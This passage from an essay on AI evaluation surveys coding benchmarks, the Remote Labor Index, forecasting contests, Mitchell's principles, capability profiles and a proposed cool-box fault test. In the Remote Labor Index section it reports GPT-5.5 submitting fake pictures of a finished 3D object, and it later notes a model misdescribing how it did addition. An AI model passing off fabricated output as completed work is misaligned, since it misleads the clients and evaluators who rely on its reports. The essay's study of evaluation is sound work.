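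| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Gemini was seven points behind Claude on the earlier version and 19 points behind on the later one. The older scores predicted the order of the models fairly well, but they poorly predicted the gap between them when the instructions left more out. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1% on the later version.

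Nobody has published a score for ordinary programmers, so a score below 50% doesn't mean that the models are half as good as people. The benchmark's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. Some criteria depend on a maintainer's preferences, which a capable newcomer might also get wrong. The criteria about fixing every instance of a bug are better evidence about understanding, because someone who understood why the first instance was a bug would have a reason to look for others.

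### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that somebody once paid for. Most came from freelancers, and they include architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is accepted.

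In October 2025, the best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on exams and coding benchmarks, succeeded on 1.7% and 2.1%. Many of the failures were basic. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

Other failures resemble the taxi networks that treated one street corner as two different places. An agent would produce several views of a house, but the house would change from one view to the next. Each picture might be convincing on its own, but nothing in the agent's process kept the building the same in all of them. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant walking through a 3D model or playing a game. Agents did best on jobs that produced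 a report, an image, audio or a chart made with code.

Results improved quickly. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元. By November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the best score of 13 months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. The limit for each project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, thinks the second agent's checks turned extra spending into better work. So some of what looked like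 missing ability in 2025 was the lack of anyone to check the files. How much is unclear, because the models and the set-up changed at the same time. Running one of the 2025 models with the new set-up would help to separate the two effects.

The same tests showed why human evaluators are still necessary. AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of the finished object. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape, but a client would have discovered it when trying to manufacture the object.

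Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. An index of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The exclusions make the index easier to run, but they also remove several of the difficulties that separate a job from an exam. Still, the rise among the projects it does cover is too large to dismiss, and anyone who cited 2.5% as proof that benchmark success meant little can no longer rely on that figure.

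Epoch AI ran a smaller test, giving models some of its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

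The two findings are compatible, because a report that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be unusable until somebody finds and fixes the rest. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks make models look more useful than they are. Designers often aim to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing them with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. For these reasons, a top leaderboard rank is weak evidence that a model can do a particular person's job, though this doesn't imply that the model understands nothing about the work.

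### Forecasts of events that had not happened

In forecasting contests, such as those that the site Metaculus runs for people and machines, a model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. The organisers can also score each forecast against the actual result, so they don't need a panel to decide what a reasonable client would think.

A single forecast is hard to mark, even when the outcome is certain. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have been right about the chance. Contests therefore score many forecasts. One simple rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% for events that happen 80% of the time will average

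$$0.8\times(1-0.8)^2+0.2\times(0-0.8)^2=0.16$$

while someone who always says 50% will average 0.25. The difference shows up only over a large number of questions, and so does any difference between people and bots.

If a bot matched professional forecasters over many questions, neither contamination nor lenient grading could explain it. On an ability-based account, this would be strong evidence of understanding, because the bot would have handled new cases across many subjects. But the bot may combine a language model with news searches and many separate estimates, so its success wouldn't show that the model would do as well alone.

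Someone with a model-based account would want to know whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a ceasefire by June and a 25% chance of one by July has contradicted herself, because any ceasefire reached by June has also been reached by July. Scoring each question separately doesn't detect such contradictions, even though they lower a forecaster's score in the long run. Researchers could check for them without waiting for the outcomes.

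A forecaster also doesn't have to act on her predictions. A bot might correctly give a 90% chance of a heatwave next week, but whoever runs the vaccine store still has to order a second refrigerator and notice if it doesn't arrive.

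## Tests designed to check grounded use

A forecaster makes grounded use of her forecast when she orders a second refrigerator and follows up if it doesn't arrive, because a mistake would leave vaccine unrefrigerated. Most benchmarks test only the forecast. Researchers who want better tests disagree about what to fix first. Some want experiments that rule out simpler explanations of a right answer. Others want scores that predict success on tasks nobody has tried yet, or tests in which a system has to act and then deal with the result.

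### Controls from animal and infant research

Mitchell presented six principles in a lecture, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and then published them in AI Magazine in 2026 as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*. First, she wants AI researchers to watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in machines. Her example is a photograph of a monkey that seems to be smiling, an expression that signals terror in monkeys. She also wants researchers to design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, vary the test items, be curious about how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study failures, including experiments that didn't work out.

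Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important, and illustrates it with Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, tapping a hoof to give his answers. People suspected his trainer of helping him, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping, which Pfungst could not hide even when he tried.

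A horse that can add and a horse that can read its questioner's face would do equally well in an ordinary demonstration, so repeating the demonstration can't show which ability the horse is using. When Pfungst removed the cues that face-reading depends on, the horse stopped answering correctly. A control can also remove what the real ability needs. Researchers did this when they gave GPT-5 questions about medical images without the images.

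A long dispute about infants shows that controls can themselves be faulty. In 2007 researchers had infants watch a puppet show in which a wooden circle tried to climb a hill. In one episode a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helpful triangle, even at six months old, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpers. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, which it reached only in the helping episodes. When they made it bounce in both kinds of episode, the infants chose each puppet about half the time. The lead researcher on the original study replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows may have hidden that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 a team from 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

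Mitchell would like to see more exchanges like this about AI. This one took 17 years, but developers replace their models much faster, so AI researchers would need test materials that others can rerun on each new model. They would also need an incentive to do such work, which, according to Mitchell, reviewers at AI conferences often dismiss as incremental.

Her fifth principle is meant to keep a system from being judged to lack an ability when it fails a test for another reason. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that infants under about nine months don't know that a hidden object still exists, because they don't look for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers think that infants do know, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. An AI agent that fails to fetch a hidden object may likewise know that the object still exists and have trouble only with steering.

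Following all six principles takes more ingenuity than money. It makes shortcuts much harder to mistake for competence, but a control rules out only the explanations that somebody has thought of. The result may also be narrow. A hospital would learn very little about whether a model could plan its deliveries from a carefully controlled test of analogies between strings of letters.

### Profiles of abilities and demands

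Capability profiles are an attempt to make such predictions. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with a high jumper. If we know she can clear two metres and no more, we can predict she will fail at three. If we know only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, we can't predict much, because we don't know how high the bars were.

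Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, measured the height of the bar for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The team, which includes the AI evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo, wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 on each scale, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and each scale, they fitted a curve of roughly this form:

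$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}$$

Here $d$ is the demand of a question, $k$ is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $a$ is the model's ability. When demand equals ability, the model has a 50% chance of success. The researchers used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one they were studying, so that other difficulties would not distort the curve.

The table compares one model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with typical questions from two mathematics benchmarks.

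| | Model's ability | GSM8K demand | OlymMATH Hard demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 | about 4 to 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 | about 4 to 5 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 | about 4 to 5 |
| Model's actual score | – | 90.5% | 13.3% |

The profile predicts success on GSM8K and trouble on OlymMATH Hard. It also implies that the model should do nearly as well on GSM8K if its quantitative reasoning fell to 3, but much worse if it fell to 1. The very low score on OlymMATH Hard is harder to predict from the profile, because the model's abilities are so close to the demands that one might expect a score nearer to half. One possible reason is that a question can push several abilities to their limit at once. If each question made three independent demands and the model met each one half the time, it would score 12.5%.

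Profiles also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark's questions ranged widely in how much they demanded of the abilities it is meant to measure, and demanded little of other abilities. None did well on both. For instance, the questions in a test of medical calculation differed mainly in how much searching through text they required.

To test the predictions, the researchers calculated how often their method gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The method averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions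 that were correct. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks, which is still a good result. Once the questions have ratings, training the predictor for one model takes only four seconds on a laptop processor, while a rival method based on a language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

The current scales have few questions at the highest level and cover only text. More fundamentally, a profile describes only how a model answers questions one at a time, so the vaccine system that reads 14°C, updates its record and then releases the delivery anyway could have an excellent profile.

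### Matching models to jobs

Prunty and colleagues, who again include Hernández-Orallo, used a related method to judge which models suit which kinds of work. They profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 questions, then asked 410 employees what their jobs require. For each important activity, such as checking or building rapport, employees imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers combined the two sets of results in a suitability score $S$:

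$$\log S=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of points that ability $k$ received and $c_k$ is the model's level of that ability on a logarithmic scale. On average, the six models scored 5.59 for factual knowledge, 1.99 for planning actions and 0.29 for object permanence, which is keeping track of things that are out of sight. An activity that depended 60% on knowledge and 40% on planning would therefore get 4.15. One that depended 40% on knowledge and 60% on object permanence would get 2.41.

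These scores only show which models or activities are a better match. They don't measure the chance of success, because the employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work demands. Averaging can also hide a disqualifying weakness. A store assistant that knows everything about vaccines but loses track of boxes would still get a respectable score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, so a single overall score would have led a manager to much the same choice of model. The same model may have come first each time because, as Prunty and colleagues say, most work draws on the same core of knowledge, language and planning. The profiles were more useful for showing that all six models were weak at planning and at reasoning about objects. Employees seldom listed object permanence as important, perhaps because people use it without noticing.

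The researchers tested their method on simulated agents with known abilities and recovered those abilities fairly well. They have not yet compared the suitability scores with how models perform in real jobs. They also tested the models without tools, though a stock database could make up for a poor memory of where things are. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, have proposed another framework that compares AI systems with human cognitive abilities. Even a perfect profile of abilities would leave out a system's tendencies, such as giving up early or taking risks, which are the subject of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

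### Tests in which a system has to act

The questions behind these profiles were in text, but hiding an object tests object permanence more directly. Mitchell recommends borrowing methods from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. Suppose a simulated agent watches a ball roll behind the left of two screens and earns a reward for reaching it. The agent could succeed by heading for the place where it last saw the ball, without keeping track of anything. The tester can rule this out by adding a wall that the agent can get around only by turning away from both screens. An agent with no record of the ball would then choose the correct screen only about half the time. The tester should also run a few trials with the ball in plain view, to check that the agent can steer.

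Tests like this catch a failure that written questions miss, because a model may explain that hidden objects still exist and yet search in the wrong place. They take longer to build, and each one covers very little. Passing the screen test would show that an agent can track a ball for a few seconds, but not that it can know what is in a warehouse.

A robot would be a harder test. Suppose a language model controlled a simulated humanoid and completed most of its tasks. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model's words can never connect to anything it does. But the success rate wouldn't explain the failures, which could come from misjudging the scene, planning badly or controlling the body badly. It also wouldn't show how the model succeeded. A control in the style of Pfungst would freeze the robot's sensor readings partway through an episode and move an object. If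 the model did as well as before, it could not have been using those readings to adjust its movements. (ARC-AGI-3 also makes a player learn by acting, though in small abstract games.)

### Effects on the people who use AI

"The next Turing tests", an August 2026 article in Science, moves further away from testing a system alone. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by the Cambridge research centre CHIA, the article proposes judging AI from three standpoints instead of asking whether it can imitate or replace a person. These are diversity (whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role), partnership (whether people become more capable by working with it or come to rely on it too much), and systemicity (whether using it is good for society as a whole).

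Testing partnership would have shown that the medical chatbots did much better alone than with members of the public. But partnership is hard to measure because people may take years to lose a skill, and the effects on a whole society are even harder to trace to one product.

Only the first standpoint has much to do with understanding. A pocket calculator can make an accountant more capable without understanding tax, and a tutor who understands algebra perfectly can make a pupil lazy by doing the homework. The article's standpoints are a good guide to whether to use a system, but someone who wants to know what the system understands needs a different test. (Hernández-Orallo is also the first author of this article, so its support for profiles is not an independent endorsement.)

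### A cool box with an invented fault

A small experiment could combine the best parts of these proposals. It needs an electric cool box with an inside light and a fan that normally runs all the time, and a workshop that can give the box a fault found in no repair manual. For example, the workshop might rewire it so that the cooler stops whenever the light is on. The workshop would prepare eight faults like this and draw one at random for each run. Suppose the box normally stays at 5°C, and warms by 6°C an hour when the cooler is off. The test would then have four steps:

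1. The system investigates. It can turn the light and the fan on or off, wait ten minutes and read the temperature. It gets eight readings and decides how to use them.
2. It answers questions about what it has learned, such as what is wrong and how warm the box will be after 45 minutes with the light on. (The answer is 9.5°C.)
3. It plans the next six hours. A camera needs the light on for a total of one hour, but the box has to stay below 8°C. An hour of continuous light would warm it to 11°C, while ten minutes of light in each hour would take it only to 6°C. The thermometer decides whether the plan worked.
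4. On another night, the workshop secretly moves the fault from the light to the fan after the system has made its plan. The system gets a reading every ten minutes. With the fan running, the box would reach 8°C in half an hour, so the system has two readings in which to notice the problem and turn the fan off.

Like *PotARCin*, the test requires several uses of one rule, and like the Remote Labor Index, it scores the finished result. The controls come from Mitchell's principles. Whoever passes messages to the system must not know the fault, because they could give unintended cues, as Clever Hans's questioners did. In some runs the system gets no readings, so even if it knows the list of eight faults, it should name the right one only about one time in eight. In other runs the workshop changes only the colour and brand of the box, which shouldn't affect the plan. A practice run on a working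 box shows whether the system can operate the switches. Human volunteers also do every part of the test.

Before the first run, the researchers would rate the demands of each step and predict the system's results from its profile. If the predictions were good for the questions but poor for the plans, that would show what text-based profiles leave out. With ten boxes, they could complete 40 six-hour plans in four nights. A success rate of 80% would have a sampling error of about six percentage points.

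| Result | Broad success is understanding | Scores can rise without competence | A score means what its evidence supports | Understanding needs an inner model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | It understands this kind of device; try others | A shortcut is unlikely, but how much practice did it have? | Good evidence about simple devices, little about vaccine stores | It probably tracks the fault; confirm by intervening inside |
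| Explains the fault but plans badly | It has only part of the ability | It has the right words without the skill | Answers can't stand in for actions | Its record of the fault may not guide its plans |
| Plans well but explains the fault wrongly | It has a practical grasp of the box | It may be following a rule of thumb | Plans are evidence of skill; explanations are not | It may have a model that it can't report |
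| Fails only when the fault moves | Its ability is narrower than it seemed | It was repeating a plan that had worked | The first result covers only unchanged boxes | New readings did not update its model |

The people who hold these positions would disagree most about a system that plans well but gives the wrong explanation, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it did addition. A system could pass the fourth step by turning off whatever is running each time the temperature rises. To check for this, the workshop could also prepare a fault that stops the cooler half an hour after the light comes on, even if the light is off again by then. Turning off the fan would not help, and a system that had worked out the delay would plan around it.

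Even if a system passed everything, someone who thinks understanding needs an inner model would want to examine its internals. With an openly available model, researchers could try to find its internal record of the fault, change "light" to "fan", and see whether the plan changed to match. A sceptic would ask for a new set of faults, since a developer who had read about the test could train a model on thousands of simulated cool boxes. If the system did as well without readings as with them, none of the four would have learned anything about how it uses measurements, and the workshop would have to invent more unusual faults.
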